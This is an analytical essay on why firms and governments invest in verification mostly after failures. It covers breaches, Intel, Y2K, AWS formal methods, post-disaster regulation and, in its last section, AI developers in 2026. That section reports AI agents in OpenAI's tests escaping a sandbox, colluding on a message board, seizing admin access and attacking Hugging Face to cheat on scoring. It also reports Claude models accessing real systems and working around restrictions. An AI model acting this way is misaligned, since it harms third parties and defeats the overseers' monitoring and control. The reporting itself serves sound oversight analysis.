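Kwon and Johnson estimate how spending changes a hospital's hazard, or its risk of a breach at any given time. When they measured investment in money, each extra unit of proactive spending went with a 4% lower hazard. For reactive spending the figure was 0.2%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Proactive spending also went with smaller breaches and lower notification costs, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*. In hospitals under outside regulatory pressure, the benefit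 of proactive spending was much weaker, at about 1% per unit.

Some hospitals do invest before a breach, and this seems to be more effective than spending after one. But the study wasn't an experiment, and hospitals that spend early may have better managers, who would have had fewer breaches anyway. A hospital that spends after a breach has already shown that its defences are weak. If it spends on detection, it will also find breaches that it would once have missed, which can make useful spending look useless. Kwon and Johnson corrected for hospitals choosing when to invest, but no correction can fully remove differences that nobody measured.

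Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) argue that how much a hospital benefits from security measures depends on whether it builds them into its daily work or adopts them symbolically. For example, a hospital that buys monitoring software to reassure its regulator may never assign anyone to read the alerts.

### Hiring after a breach

Job advertisements measure firms' reactions more directly. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,435 American organisations that had suffered a breach with 87,628 that had not. Security postings at the breached firms rose 31% from the six months before their first breach to the six months after, but postings of all kinds rose 26%, so most of that increase was probably ordinary growth.

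Bana and colleagues found that a breach raised a firm's chance of advertising a security job in a given month by 2.1 percentage points, after allowing for what happened at other firms. The effect was larger, at 3.6 points, when the breach involved hacking or card fraud, and absent when the firm had lost paper records or portable devices. Postings for unrelated jobs didn't increase, which makes it more likely that the breach caused the rise in security postings.

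The chance that a breached firm advertised for lawyers or public relations staff also rose by 2.1 percentage points. Breached firms advertised about 0.4 more security jobs a month, compared with a usual 3.2, while the number of legal and public relations postings showed no clear increase. Firms whose breaches attracted a lot of press coverage and web searches shifted their hiring towards security.

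This reaction is much smaller than the immediate and significant increases that Gordon, Loeb and colleagues found at Target, JPMorgan Chase and two other companies. Those four breaches were famous, unlike most. Bana and colleagues cite a review that found listed firms lose only about 0.3% of their value in the short term after a breach, apart from a few catastrophic cases. The basic model predicts a small reaction if a breach costs the firm that little. Job postings don't include any work that firms gave to contractors, so the true reaction may be larger.

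Some reactions are mainly for show. *Learning from Digital Failures?* (Say and Vasudeva, 2020) followed 8,760 listed American firms from 2005 to 2016. After a breach, firms were more likely to replace their chief technology officer, but this had no significant effect on later breaches. They were also more likely to sell subsidiaries in unrelated businesses, and those that did had fewer breaches afterwards. Say and Vasudeva think such sales let a firm standardise its systems. A simpler explanation is that a firm with fewer subsidiaries has fewer computers to attack.

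All these studies cover only breaches that somebody discovered and reported, and Bana and colleagues note that the vast majority stay hidden. A firm that ignores security may never notice a breach, so it can end up in the comparison group of firms with no known breach.

### Learning from other firms

A firm could learn from a rival's disaster without suffering one itself. Ashraf (2022), in *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance*, found that after their peers suffered breaches, unbreached firms reported fewer material weaknesses, which are serious flaws in the controls behind a company's accounts. These firms may have improved their controls, though a firm that checks less carefully will also report fewer flaws.

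Warnings can also have an effect. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) reports that 64% of 602 organisations surveyed after a breach planned to spend more on security as a result. In May 2026, researchers went back to 456 of them, and 85% planned to spend more after learning how well the latest AI models could carry out attacks. All of these organisations had already had an incident and were reporting plans rather than actual spending, which weakens IBM's interpretation that organisations are starting to invest before an incident. IBM also sells security services. Some firms do seem to be acting on the fear of attacks, since cybersecurity job postings in the first quarter of 2026 were 11% higher than a year earlier, according to The Star's *One job that is growing in the AI era* (2026).

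### Does the caution last?

In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler argue that firms' focus swings between safety and other goals. They developed the idea from the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, 17 years apart, and tested it on drug companies.

UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of 146 drug companies had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, such as withdrawing a drug for safety reasons. Those companies then applied for significantly fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles on new clinical trials. Their caution faded as staff left, new executives arrived and a period without serious errors made people complacent. Polidoro, one of the study's researchers, said that no company in the sample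 managed to focus equally on safety and other goals.

Some of this swing could happen without any learning. If a company is most likely to have an error when it has been unusually busy with new products, that activity will tend to fall back towards its average afterwards. Regulators may also demand more trials after an error, whether or not the company has become more careful.

Research on rocket launches is more encouraging. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Madsen and Desai found that organisations that launch satellites learn more from failures than from successes. They also retain what they learn from failures longer, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

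However, studies in this field usually relate the chance of failure to the numbers of past successes and failures, and this method can find learning where there is none. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, tried it on random data in which every attempt had a 1% chance of failing, regardless of earlier results. The method found statistically significant effects about half the time, rather than the roughly 5% expected by chance.

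One reason is that the count of successes rises between two failures and is highest just when the second one occurs, so past successes seem to make failure more likely. The true failure rate is constant, so the method offsets this by making past failures seem to prevent new ones.

Bennett and Snyder list Madsen and Desai's paper among those that used a similar method, but say their criticism doesn't necessarily refute any particular study. They also examined more than 111,000 American liver transplants. Under the usual method, hospitals appeared to learn from patients' deaths, but the effect was only about half as large as the one the method produces in random data. Under a better method, a death within a day of surgery was associated with a slightly higher chance that the next patient would die.

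The cleanest evidence on fading caution comes from homeowners. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2013) examines US flood insurance purchases over 18 years. Which communities flood in a given year is close to random, so careless buyers can't have caused the flood, whereas a careless firm can cause its own breach. The government also sets the price of the insurance, which doesn't change after a flood.

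Insurance purchases rose by as much as 9% after a flood, then declined steadily, with no detectable effect nine years later. The same rise and fall followed a second flood. Most communities had decades of flood records, so residents could learn very little about the risk from one more flood. Purchases also rose, by about a third as much, in communities that did not flood but received the same local television news.

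Insurance purchases fell back faster in communities with growing populations, which suggests that part of the forgetting happens because newcomers replace people who remember. A firm with high staff turnover may lose its caution in the same way. But buying insurance is different from checking, and a firm can write down what it has learned in a procedure that outlasts its staff.

Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, found that the rise in insurance after one large flood vanished after three years inside the official flood zone but was highly persistent just outside it. One possible explanation is that people inside the zone already knew about the risk and were only reminded of it, while those outside learned that they had been wrong to feel safe.

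### Intel's division error

Intel's response to a faulty processor lasted much longer than nine years. In 1994, a mathematician named Thomas Nicely noticed that a computer with Intel's new Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong. The processor used a built-in table to do division, and five entries that should have been 2 were 0. For example, dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

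Intel had found the error itself some months earlier and planned to correct it quietly in a later version. Intel estimated that a typical user would get a wrong answer once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold Pentium computers but also made a competing processor, estimated that some users would get one every 24 days, and stopped shipping the computers. IBM's estimate was higher because it assumed that users did far more divisions a day, with numbers more likely to trigger the error.

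At first, Intel replaced the processor only for customers who could show that they needed accurate division. After weeks of bad publicity, it offered a replacement to anyone who asked. In January 1995 it announced a charge of $475 million, compared with a 1994 profit of about $2.3 billion. Few users can have lost much from wrong answers, so Intel's share of the total loss (ϑ) was probably well above 1. Customers could also check the processor themselves by typing one division into a spreadsheet.

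Testing was unlikely to rule out such an error. About one in nine billion random pairs of numbers triggered it, so by the rule of three, Intel would have needed about 27 billion random divisions without a mistake to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below that. A formal proof covers every pair, and division suits formal proof because an international standard defines the correct answer exactly.

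Intel later made formal verification a regular part of processor design. In 2001 Bob Bentley, who managed the checking of the Pentium 4, reported that formal verification had found more than 100 errors in the design. About 20 would probably have escaped every other check before manufacture. Two were in the arithmetic unit, and Bentley thought they could have led to another recall like the one in 1994. In 2009 Intel engineers described replacing much of the usual testing with formal verification for the part of the Core i7 that carries out calculations.

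The change lasted partly because Intel learned a new method that it could teach to new staff, whereas a firm that only resolves to be more careful has nothing to teach them. The method also kept finding errors, so managers could see what the money was achieving. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, the $475 million cost of the recall would pay for a team of 50 for more than 47 years, and the team would cover its cost by preventing one such recall in that time.

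Intel might have adopted formal verification even without the recall, because processors were becoming much more complicated. Its rival AMD had specialists prove that the division method in its K5 processor was correct, without having had a recall of its own. Formal verification also didn't protect Intel from other kinds of failure. In 2011 Intel recalled a supporting chip because a transistor in it wore out too quickly. It expected the recall to cost $700 million, plus $300 million in lost sales.

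### The year 2000

The largest known case of checking before a disaster is the year 2000 repair effort. Programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would treat 2000 as 1900. A bank's program might then calculate a century of interest, or a factory's program might discard new stock as expired.

The consulting firm Gartner estimated that Y2K repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. The US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion. Part of this money replaced old computers that firms would soon have replaced anyway.

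Most large organisations fixed the Year 2000 bug in time, for several reasons. The deadline couldn't move, so a manager couldn't leave the problem to a successor. An engineer could set a test computer's clock forward and show the manager the failure. Some systems also failed before 2000. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the maker of its cash registers, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000.

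The incentives were unusually strong too. A firm that couldn't send bills in January would bear most of the loss itself. Large customers asked suppliers for proof that their systems were ready, and the SEC required listed companies to report on their progress. Competition did little to discourage preparation, because every rival had the same deadline.

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still argue about whether the preparation was necessary. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of it was wasted. Countries that spent far less, such as Italy, also had few problems, as did many small firms that prepared little. For these firms, fixing faults as they appeared might have been better. Suppose a shop could pay $5,000 to have its computers checked, or accept a 10% chance of a fault that would cost $10,000 in repairs and lost sales. Waiting has an expected cost of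 $1,000.

Defenders of the Y2K effort reply that the countries that spent less depended less on computers, started late enough to use other people's tools, and ran software that American suppliers had already fixed. Those countries may therefore have had few failures partly because others spent more. Some of the faults that remained did harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome.

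The two sides are partly talking about different systems. A large bank's old accounting programs made thousands of date calculations and had no quick substitute, so checking them was almost certainly worthwhile, though checking every office computer probably was not. A fixed date and heavy publicity can make firms check in time, but can also make them check too much, and we can't tell from the lack of failures which firms checked too much.

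### Formal methods at Amazon

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing and storage to other companies, began using a formal language called TLA+ in 2011, although they had no deadline to meet. An engineer uses TLA+ to write a precise description of how a system should behave, and a program called a model checker searches the possible orders of events for one that breaks a rule such as "never lose a customer's data".

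Chris Newcombe and five colleagues described the results in a 2015 article, *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*. By then, seven teams had used TLA+. In DynamoDB, a database service, the model checker found an error that could lose data, but only after a particular sequence of 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had not caught it. New users of the language needed two to three weeks to get useful results.

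AWS had a strong reason to take rare errors seriously because its storage service was handling more than a million requests a second at peak. At 1.1 million requests a second, an event with a one-in-a-trillion chance per request happens about every ten and a half days. AWS could therefore expect to see repeatedly a fault that most firms might not see for decades. The engineers also found that they could make systems faster, because they could use the model checker to test whether a risky change was safe. Managers could see that benefit even if no disaster occurred.

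AWS had a serious failure in April 2011, when a fault in its storage network disrupted well-known websites for days. Newcombe and colleagues don't present their work as a response to that outage, but the outage may have made managers more receptive to it. All six authors worked for Amazon, and a company is more likely to publish a success than an experiment its engineers abandoned.

Formal methods also protect only the parts of a system that somebody has described formally. In October 2025, a major AWS outage began in DynamoDB when two automated processes updating its internet addresses interfered with each other and left an empty record. A model checker can find this kind of mistake in the order of events.

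### What early investors share

A firm that bears the loss from a failure can still fail to check early. Knight Capital bore more than its share of the loss from its faulty router, yet it had skipped cheap checks. Firms can also fail to prepare when they know the date of a possible failure. Many small firms did little to prepare for the year 2000 computer problem, though some of them may have judged correctly that they didn't need to. Customers could check the arithmetic of Intel's chip with a spreadsheet, but that only helped once somebody knew which numbers to try.

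In both the year 2000 effort and Amazon's work, engineers could demonstrate a failure before it happened in real use, which Knight's could not. They could set a clock forward or show colleagues the 35 steps that would lose data. A manager who sees the system fail in a test no longer has to trust someone's estimate of a small probability. But a demonstration isn't always enough. Boeing's test pilot experienced the dangerous failure in a simulator in 2012, and the company still didn't act on it. A firm that found a date error in 1998 gained nothing by ignoring it, whereas Boeing stood to lose up to $400 million if the problem led to simulator training.

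## Why do rules follow disasters, and do they last?

A rule can make a firm check its systems even when a demonstration of the danger hasn't persuaded it to. But governments often write such rules only after a disaster, and sometimes weaken or repeal them within a few years.

### Who has a reason to lobby

Suppose 20 firms use the system in the running example without the $3 million check, and each bears half of the losses it causes. A rule requiring the check would save each firm $2 million a year, so each would be $1 million worse off. The rule would save everyone else $40 million a year, twice the firms' combined loss. But if 40 million people share that saving equally, each gains only $1. Each firm therefore has a good reason to hire a lobbyist to oppose the rule, while hardly anyone else has enough at stake to write a letter supporting it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that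 small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

A disaster gives some people outside the industry a large stake in the industry's rules. If one failure costs 10,000 people a total of $200 million, they lose an average of $20,000 each. A new rule won't repay them, but many will want one anyway. After the 737 MAX crashes, relatives of the dead lobbied Congress to change how the FAA certifies aircraft.

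Disasters are also what political scientists call focusing events, sudden events that make the public and policymakers pay more attention to a problem. Birkland's *After Disaster* studies earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as examples. Both groups often demand a solution after a focusing event, but they don't necessarily find the right one. In a later draft paper, Birkland (2019) questions whether an event at a particular place and time makes the causes of a problem less ambiguous.

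### What voters reward

Politicians may also gain more from helping after a disaster than from preventing one. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they combined election results with federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness, and with the damage from storms, floods and other natural disasters. They then compared each county with itself across elections, adjusting for national swings in the vote.

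Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person increased the president's party's share of a county's vote by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated the return on preparedness spending. An extra 1% over two four-year election cycles cost about $6.7 million and was associated with 0.105% less damage in the next cycle. On average damage of $47 billion, that saves $49.4 million, or about $7.37 for each dollar spent. They assumed that preparations wear out by 6% a year and that money could earn 4% elsewhere, so each cycle's saving counts for about a third less than the one before. All future savings add up to about $15 for each dollar spent.

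The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about $1.60 to $13 for the saving in one cycle, based on the study's standard error. The $15 is also an average, so the next dollar would have saved less if the government had already paid for the most urgent projects.

Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and not spending on shared needs such as clearing debris. They may therefore favor personal payments over public goods, rather than relief over prevention. Impatience is a weaker explanation, because voters also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. A rule that makes software more reliable is also a public good, so politicians would probably get little credit for it.

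Later research disputes the idea that voters don't value preparation. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Both findings could be right, because people can want preparation and still not notice which politicians funded it.

### Trading systems after Knight

For over two decades, the SEC inspected the technology of stock exchanges and clearing agencies, which settle trades, under a voluntary programme. In 2004 the GAO recommended making the programme's standards compulsory, because it believed some participants had failed to act properly on the inspectors' advice. The SEC did not propose this until March 2013, more than eight years later and seven months after Knight's failure. The SEC's *Improving Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2013) named Knight among the incidents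 behind the proposal, along with the troubled stock market debuts of Facebook and the exchange operator BATS.

The SEC adopted the rule, Regulation SCI, in November 2014. The organisations it covers must have policies for keeping their systems reliable and secure, report failures to the SEC, and test their backup systems with the firms that use them. Objective, qualified people must also review the systems every year. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2014), the rule applied to about 44 organisations: 18 exchanges, 14 alternative trading systems, eight clearing agencies, two distributors of market data and two self-regulatory bodies.

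The SEC's *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014) covers some alternative trading systems, which are marketplaces for shares that aren't registered exchanges. Brokers often run these marketplaces, but the rule doesn't cover a broker's other systems, so it would probably not have covered Knight's faulty router, which was part of its brokerage business. The main threshold for an alternative trading system is 1% of the dollar value of trading in US-listed shares. No alternative trading system handled more than 5% in the 18 weeks of 2014 that the SEC examined, while Knight had handled about 10%.

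The SEC gave two main reasons for leaving brokers out. Brokers already had to follow the Market Access Rule, which had applied to Knight when its router failed, and the agency preferred to start with roughly the organisations in the voluntary programme and expand gradually. Knight's failure helped put the subject on the agenda, but that older programme largely determined whom the rule covered. Advanced Trading's *Tweaking Reg SCI, 5 Points of Contention* reports that a major objection in letters to the SEC was that the rule would not have prevented Knight's loss. The rule also didn't require a "kill switch" to stop a faulty system.

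The firms that would pay for the rule took part in writing it. The SEC received 60 comment letters, many of them from exchanges, brokers and trade groups. KCG, formed by Knight's merger with Getco, was among those that wanted narrower coverage. The SEC kept most of the coverage it had proposed but relaxed some duties. For example, it replaced 30 days' notice of each important system change with a quarterly report. Some of these changes may have improved the rule, since a month's notice could delay urgent repairs. The proposal made an exception for emergencies, however.

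In March 2023 the SEC proposed extending Regulation SCI to the largest brokers. The agency estimated that 17 would qualify, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes to Expand Reg SCI*. One threshold was 10% of trading in US-listed shares, so a firm of Knight's size would have been close to it. The brokers' trade association, SIFMA, called the thresholds arbitrary and anticompetitive and said the benefits did not justify the enormous cost, according to Finadium.

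The SEC (2025) withdrew the proposal and 13 others in June 2025. It gave no reason (Tang and Schmieder, 2025, *SEC Withdraws 14 Proposed Rules*), but said it would issue a new proposal if it returned to the subject. Nearly 13 years after Knight's failure, the SEC had still not extended the rule to firms like Knight.

### Aircraft certification after the 737 MAX

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, 21 months after the second 737 MAX crash. In response to the problems with MCAS, the law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, including how it could fail. They must also give airlines and pilots information about such systems. These requirements would have made it much harder for Boeing to avoid disclosing the 2016 redesign or to leave MCAS out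 of the manual.

The law still lets the FAA delegate decisions to manufacturers, but with limits. The FAA must review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates certain decisions about critical new features. It must also approve each of the manufacturer's employees who will act on its behalf, and managers may not interfere with their work. The manufacturer still pays these employees, so the conflict of interest remains.

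The FAA has carried out parts of the law slowly. The law required it to make manufacturers adopt safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and reducing risks. The FAA issued that rule in April 2024 and gave existing manufacturers until 2027 to comply. The law also set up an expert panel to review how manufacturers use their delegated powers. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit of representatives had reduced opportunities for retaliation against them, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions.

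Congress has already relaxed one requirement. The law barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting pilots to faults. Two versions of the 737 MAX were still awaiting certification, and neither had one. Adding it would have made their cockpits differ from those of other 737s, and pilots might have needed more training. Boeing argued that a common cockpit was safer, while relatives of crash victims opposed an exemption. Congress exempted both versions that December but required two other safety improvements across the 737 MAX fleet. The exemption may have been reasonable on safety grounds, but it also preserved the uniformity that had given Boeing a reason not to examine MCAS too closely.

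The FAA has also started to give back some powers it took from Boeing after the crashes. Since September 2025, it has let Boeing issue some of the certificates that new 737 MAX aircraft need before delivery. These certificates concern whether an individual aircraft matches the approved design, so the change doesn't undo the new limits on approving designs.

### Software attestation after SolarWinds

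In May 2021, five months after the discovery of the SolarWinds breach, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity. The order required NIST to publish guidance on secure software development. In September 2022 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies that before using a supplier's software, they had to obtain an attestation, a signed statement that the supplier had followed the recommended practices. These practices included separating and protecting the computers used to build software, which the attackers had broken into at SolarWinds.

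The government took until March 2024 to finish a common form. Agencies then had to collect it by June for critical software and by September for all other software. The final deadline fell almost four years after the breach was discovered.

An attestation is cheap because nobody has to inspect the supplier. It gives assurance only if suppliers expect to be caught when they sign falsely. If a supplier has a 5% chance of being caught and would lose $10 million if it were, the expected penalty is $500,000. A supplier that cares only about money would sign falsely rather than spend $1 million on the missing practices. The form could still help honest suppliers notice something they had overlooked.

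On 23 January 2026, OMB's director repealed the requirement. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called it a set of "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He added that it kept agencies from tailoring requirements to their own needs and neglected insecure hardware. Agencies must still have their own policies for checking software and hardware. They may also keep using the form and require suppliers to list a program's components.

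The repeal came with some warning. The Trump administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal procurement rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

The complaint about hardware is fair, since the requirement was designed around an attack on software. The claim that the form was unproven is harder to assess. The memorandum cites no data, but supporters would also struggle to show that the form worked, because nobody would see the breaches it prevented. The full requirement had been in force for only about 16 months.

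Critics of the repeal object mainly to the loss of a common standard. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts that the new "ad hoc approach" will create more uncertainty for software companies. But *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026), another law firm's note, says the old requirement had also created some uncertainty.

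Separate requirements could also cost more. If a supplier to 20 agencies spent $20,000 on one common form, it would spend $100,000 answering 20 different questionnaires at $5,000 each. Agencies also have a reason to free ride, because one agency's careful questions may improve a product that all of them use. These problems will be small if most agencies keep the old form.

### Why some rules last longer

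| | Disaster | Rule adopted | Later setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation SCI | August 2012 | November 2014 | SEC withdrew the extension to large brokers in June 2025 |
| Aircraft certification law | October 2018 and March 2019 | December 2020 | Congress relaxed one requirement in December 2022 |
| Software attestation | Discovered in December 2020 | September 2022 | OMB repealed it in January 2026 |

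Legal form probably explains part of the difference. One official could end the attestation requirement with a two-page memorandum. To repeal Regulation SCI, the SEC would normally have to publish a proposal and consider comments, and only Congress can repeal the certification law. But three cases are too few to separate legal form from other causes, such as a change of president or the number of deaths.

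### Rules made without a disaster

Some rules are made before a disaster. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar, California, to discuss the risks of combining DNA from different organisms, a technique that had not yet caused any known accident. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines for the research it funded, then loosened them over the next few years as no evidence of the expected dangers appeared. The scientists who understood the risk had asked for the restrictions themselves, which is unusual in industry.

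The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is a closer comparison for the attestation rule. It applies to most software and internet-connected devices sold in the EU. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022, citing several earlier attacks rather than a single disaster, and it became law in December 2024. Manufacturers must assess security risks, design their products to reduce them, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. They may check most products themselves, but some, such as firewalls, need an outside assessment. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide sales, whichever is higher.

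The law also addresses the free-riding problem that Heartbleed exposed. It largely exempts volunteers who publish open-source code without selling it. A company that puts such code into a commercial product must check it, report any flaws it finds to the maintainers, and share any fix it has written.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027, so it's too early to say whether the law makes software safer.

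The EU may have been able to act without a single disaster partly because some large firms also had a reason to support the law. Companies that sell across Europe would rather follow one set of rules than a different set in each country. The firms in the earlier example had only a reason to oppose a law.

### Should governments wait?

The case for waiting to regulate is that regulators know little about a new technology. They may require checks that do no good, or write a mistaken assumption into the rules. For example, the FAA's existing assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds made MCAS look safer than it was. If firms are still trying different methods, an early rule may also lock in a poor method.

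The argument against waiting for a disaster is that some losses can't be reversed. Regulators learned a great deal from the 737 MAX crashes, but only after 346 people had died. Rules written after a disaster can also be too narrow. The 2020 law deals at length with flight-control systems and pilots, while the door plug that blew out in 2024 was missing its bolts.

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described a dilemma behind this argument. A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive.

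A simple example shows how much depends on whether governments can reverse their decisions. Suppose a rule would cost an industry $60 million a year. There's a 50% chance that the technology is dangerous and the rule would prevent some amount of harm each year, and a 50% chance that it is safe and the rule would prevent none. After one year everyone finds out which is true, and the industry then uses the technology for another ten years. The table ignores interest.

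| What the government can do after the first year | Harm the rule must prevent each year, if the technology is dangerous, to be worth adopting now |
|---|---|
| Adopt or repeal the rule easily | More than $120 million |
| Adopt it, but never repeal it | More than $720 million |
| Repeal it, but not adopt it if it missed the first chance | More than about $65 million |

If the government can easily adopt or repeal the rule later, only the first year matters. The rule costs $60 million that year and has an even chance of being useful, so to be worth adopting now, it must prevent at least $120 million in harm that year if it proves useful. If the government can't repeal the rule, adopting it also carries an even chance of wasting $60 million a year for ten years. If the government can't adopt it later, waiting could mean ten years of preventable harm.

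The American cases look more like the third row than the second. OMB repealed the attestation requirement easily, while the SEC needed a series of failures before it could make its voluntary programme compulsory as Regulation SCI, which it then failed to extend. But Regulation SCI has lasted more than a decade, so governments can't count on being able to drop every rule that proves useless.

The example also assumes that everyone learns the truth after a year at no cost. This is reasonable when failures are small and frequent, because regulators can learn from them without much harm, so waiting makes sense. It's a poor assumption for a system that fails once in 50 years, because the first clear evidence may be a disaster.

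Regulators need detailed knowledge to write a rule against a particular fault, and that knowledge may come only from accidents. They need much less to write a rule that limits the damage from any fault, such as one requiring an automatic stop or a staged release. A government could therefore require these safeguards early, with less risk of choosing the wrong ones.

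## Are AI companies repeating the pattern?

Several AI developers had serious failures during their own tests in 2026, so we can compare what they checked before and after those failures. There is less evidence on deployers, the firms that use AI systems, and most of it concerns AI-written code.

### What developers spend

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives some figures in staff and time rather than money. AI models learn partly by practising tasks that a program scores. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped changing these tasks for about a month while it rebuilt its system for reviewing them. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. Some were broken, and others rewarded cheating.

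That spring Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. If each engineer costs $500,000 a year and stayed for three months, they cost about $19 million in total. Kahn (2026) reports that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, which would make $19 million about two and a half hours of revenue. The features the engineers would have built were probably worth much more than that.

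These figures cover special efforts, and Anthropic's post gives no total for its spending on verification. Without that total and an estimate of the losses that verification prevents, outsiders can't tell whether the company spends enough.

Testing time before release is also hard to compare. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster. That may be true, but one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months.

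In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling very advanced AI. People familiar with the research team told Fortune in 2024 that the team never received close to that amount. This research was broader than verification, but the case shows why a pledge is poor evidence of the resources a company actually provides.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

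In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities and relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain them. The agents were supposed to work separately.

Two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, later examined the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat.

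Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and concluded the next day that it was probably connected to the break-in.

There had been warnings. METR (2026) had found in its June progress report that agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their limits or deceived people, and that the quality of companies' monitoring varied. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists more specific ones:

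- In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to one of these tests and discovered a message board, but advised that the test need not stop.
- On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet by another route the next day.

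OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. Its decision on 27 June is easier to excuse than the one on 7 July. A large company receives many alerts, and most come to nothing, but by 7 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken over part of its own network. Like Knight Capital after its $7.5 million loss in 2011, OpenAI repaired the system that had failed without asking what else could fail in the same way.

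OpenAI already used AI monitors to read the reasoning of agents that wrote code for its staff, but it used them less in research. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after learning what the agents had done.

A low ϑ (the firm's share of the loss) doesn't explain these decisions well. The activity that staff investigated in June and early July was inside OpenAI's own network, so the company had its own reasons to stop it. It's more likely that staff misjudged how far the agents would go. Stopping one set of tests in June would also have cost much less than what followed, when OpenAI paused training for two weeks, according to Kahn, and shut down the model that had led the attack.

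California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The earlier warnings are likely to matter in that case. A large award would give every developer a stronger financial reason to act on such warnings.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI has restricted network access for its research systems and is extending its AI monitors to training and testing. The most severe alerts now reach staff at any hour, and staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the test would continue unless the staff on call had a reason to stop it.

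OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that the search found that four models had reached the open internet. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although the instructions told Claude it had no internet access.

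Anthropic stresses that these incidents were narrower than OpenAI's. Claude didn't coordinate with other agents or hide what it had done, and in some cases it tried to stop. But when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked the systems.

Anthropic learned from another firm's failure, as some firms do after a competitor's data breach, but it could have searched its records earlier. Before July, it generally ran automated reviews only after tests had finished, and only on a sample of the transcripts. Its security work in the spring had also overlooked tests run by outside partners.

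After the incidents, Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and some of its riskier training. It built a monitor that can block an escape attempt as it happens, and asked partners to confirm before every test that the sandbox is closed. In October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported more unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

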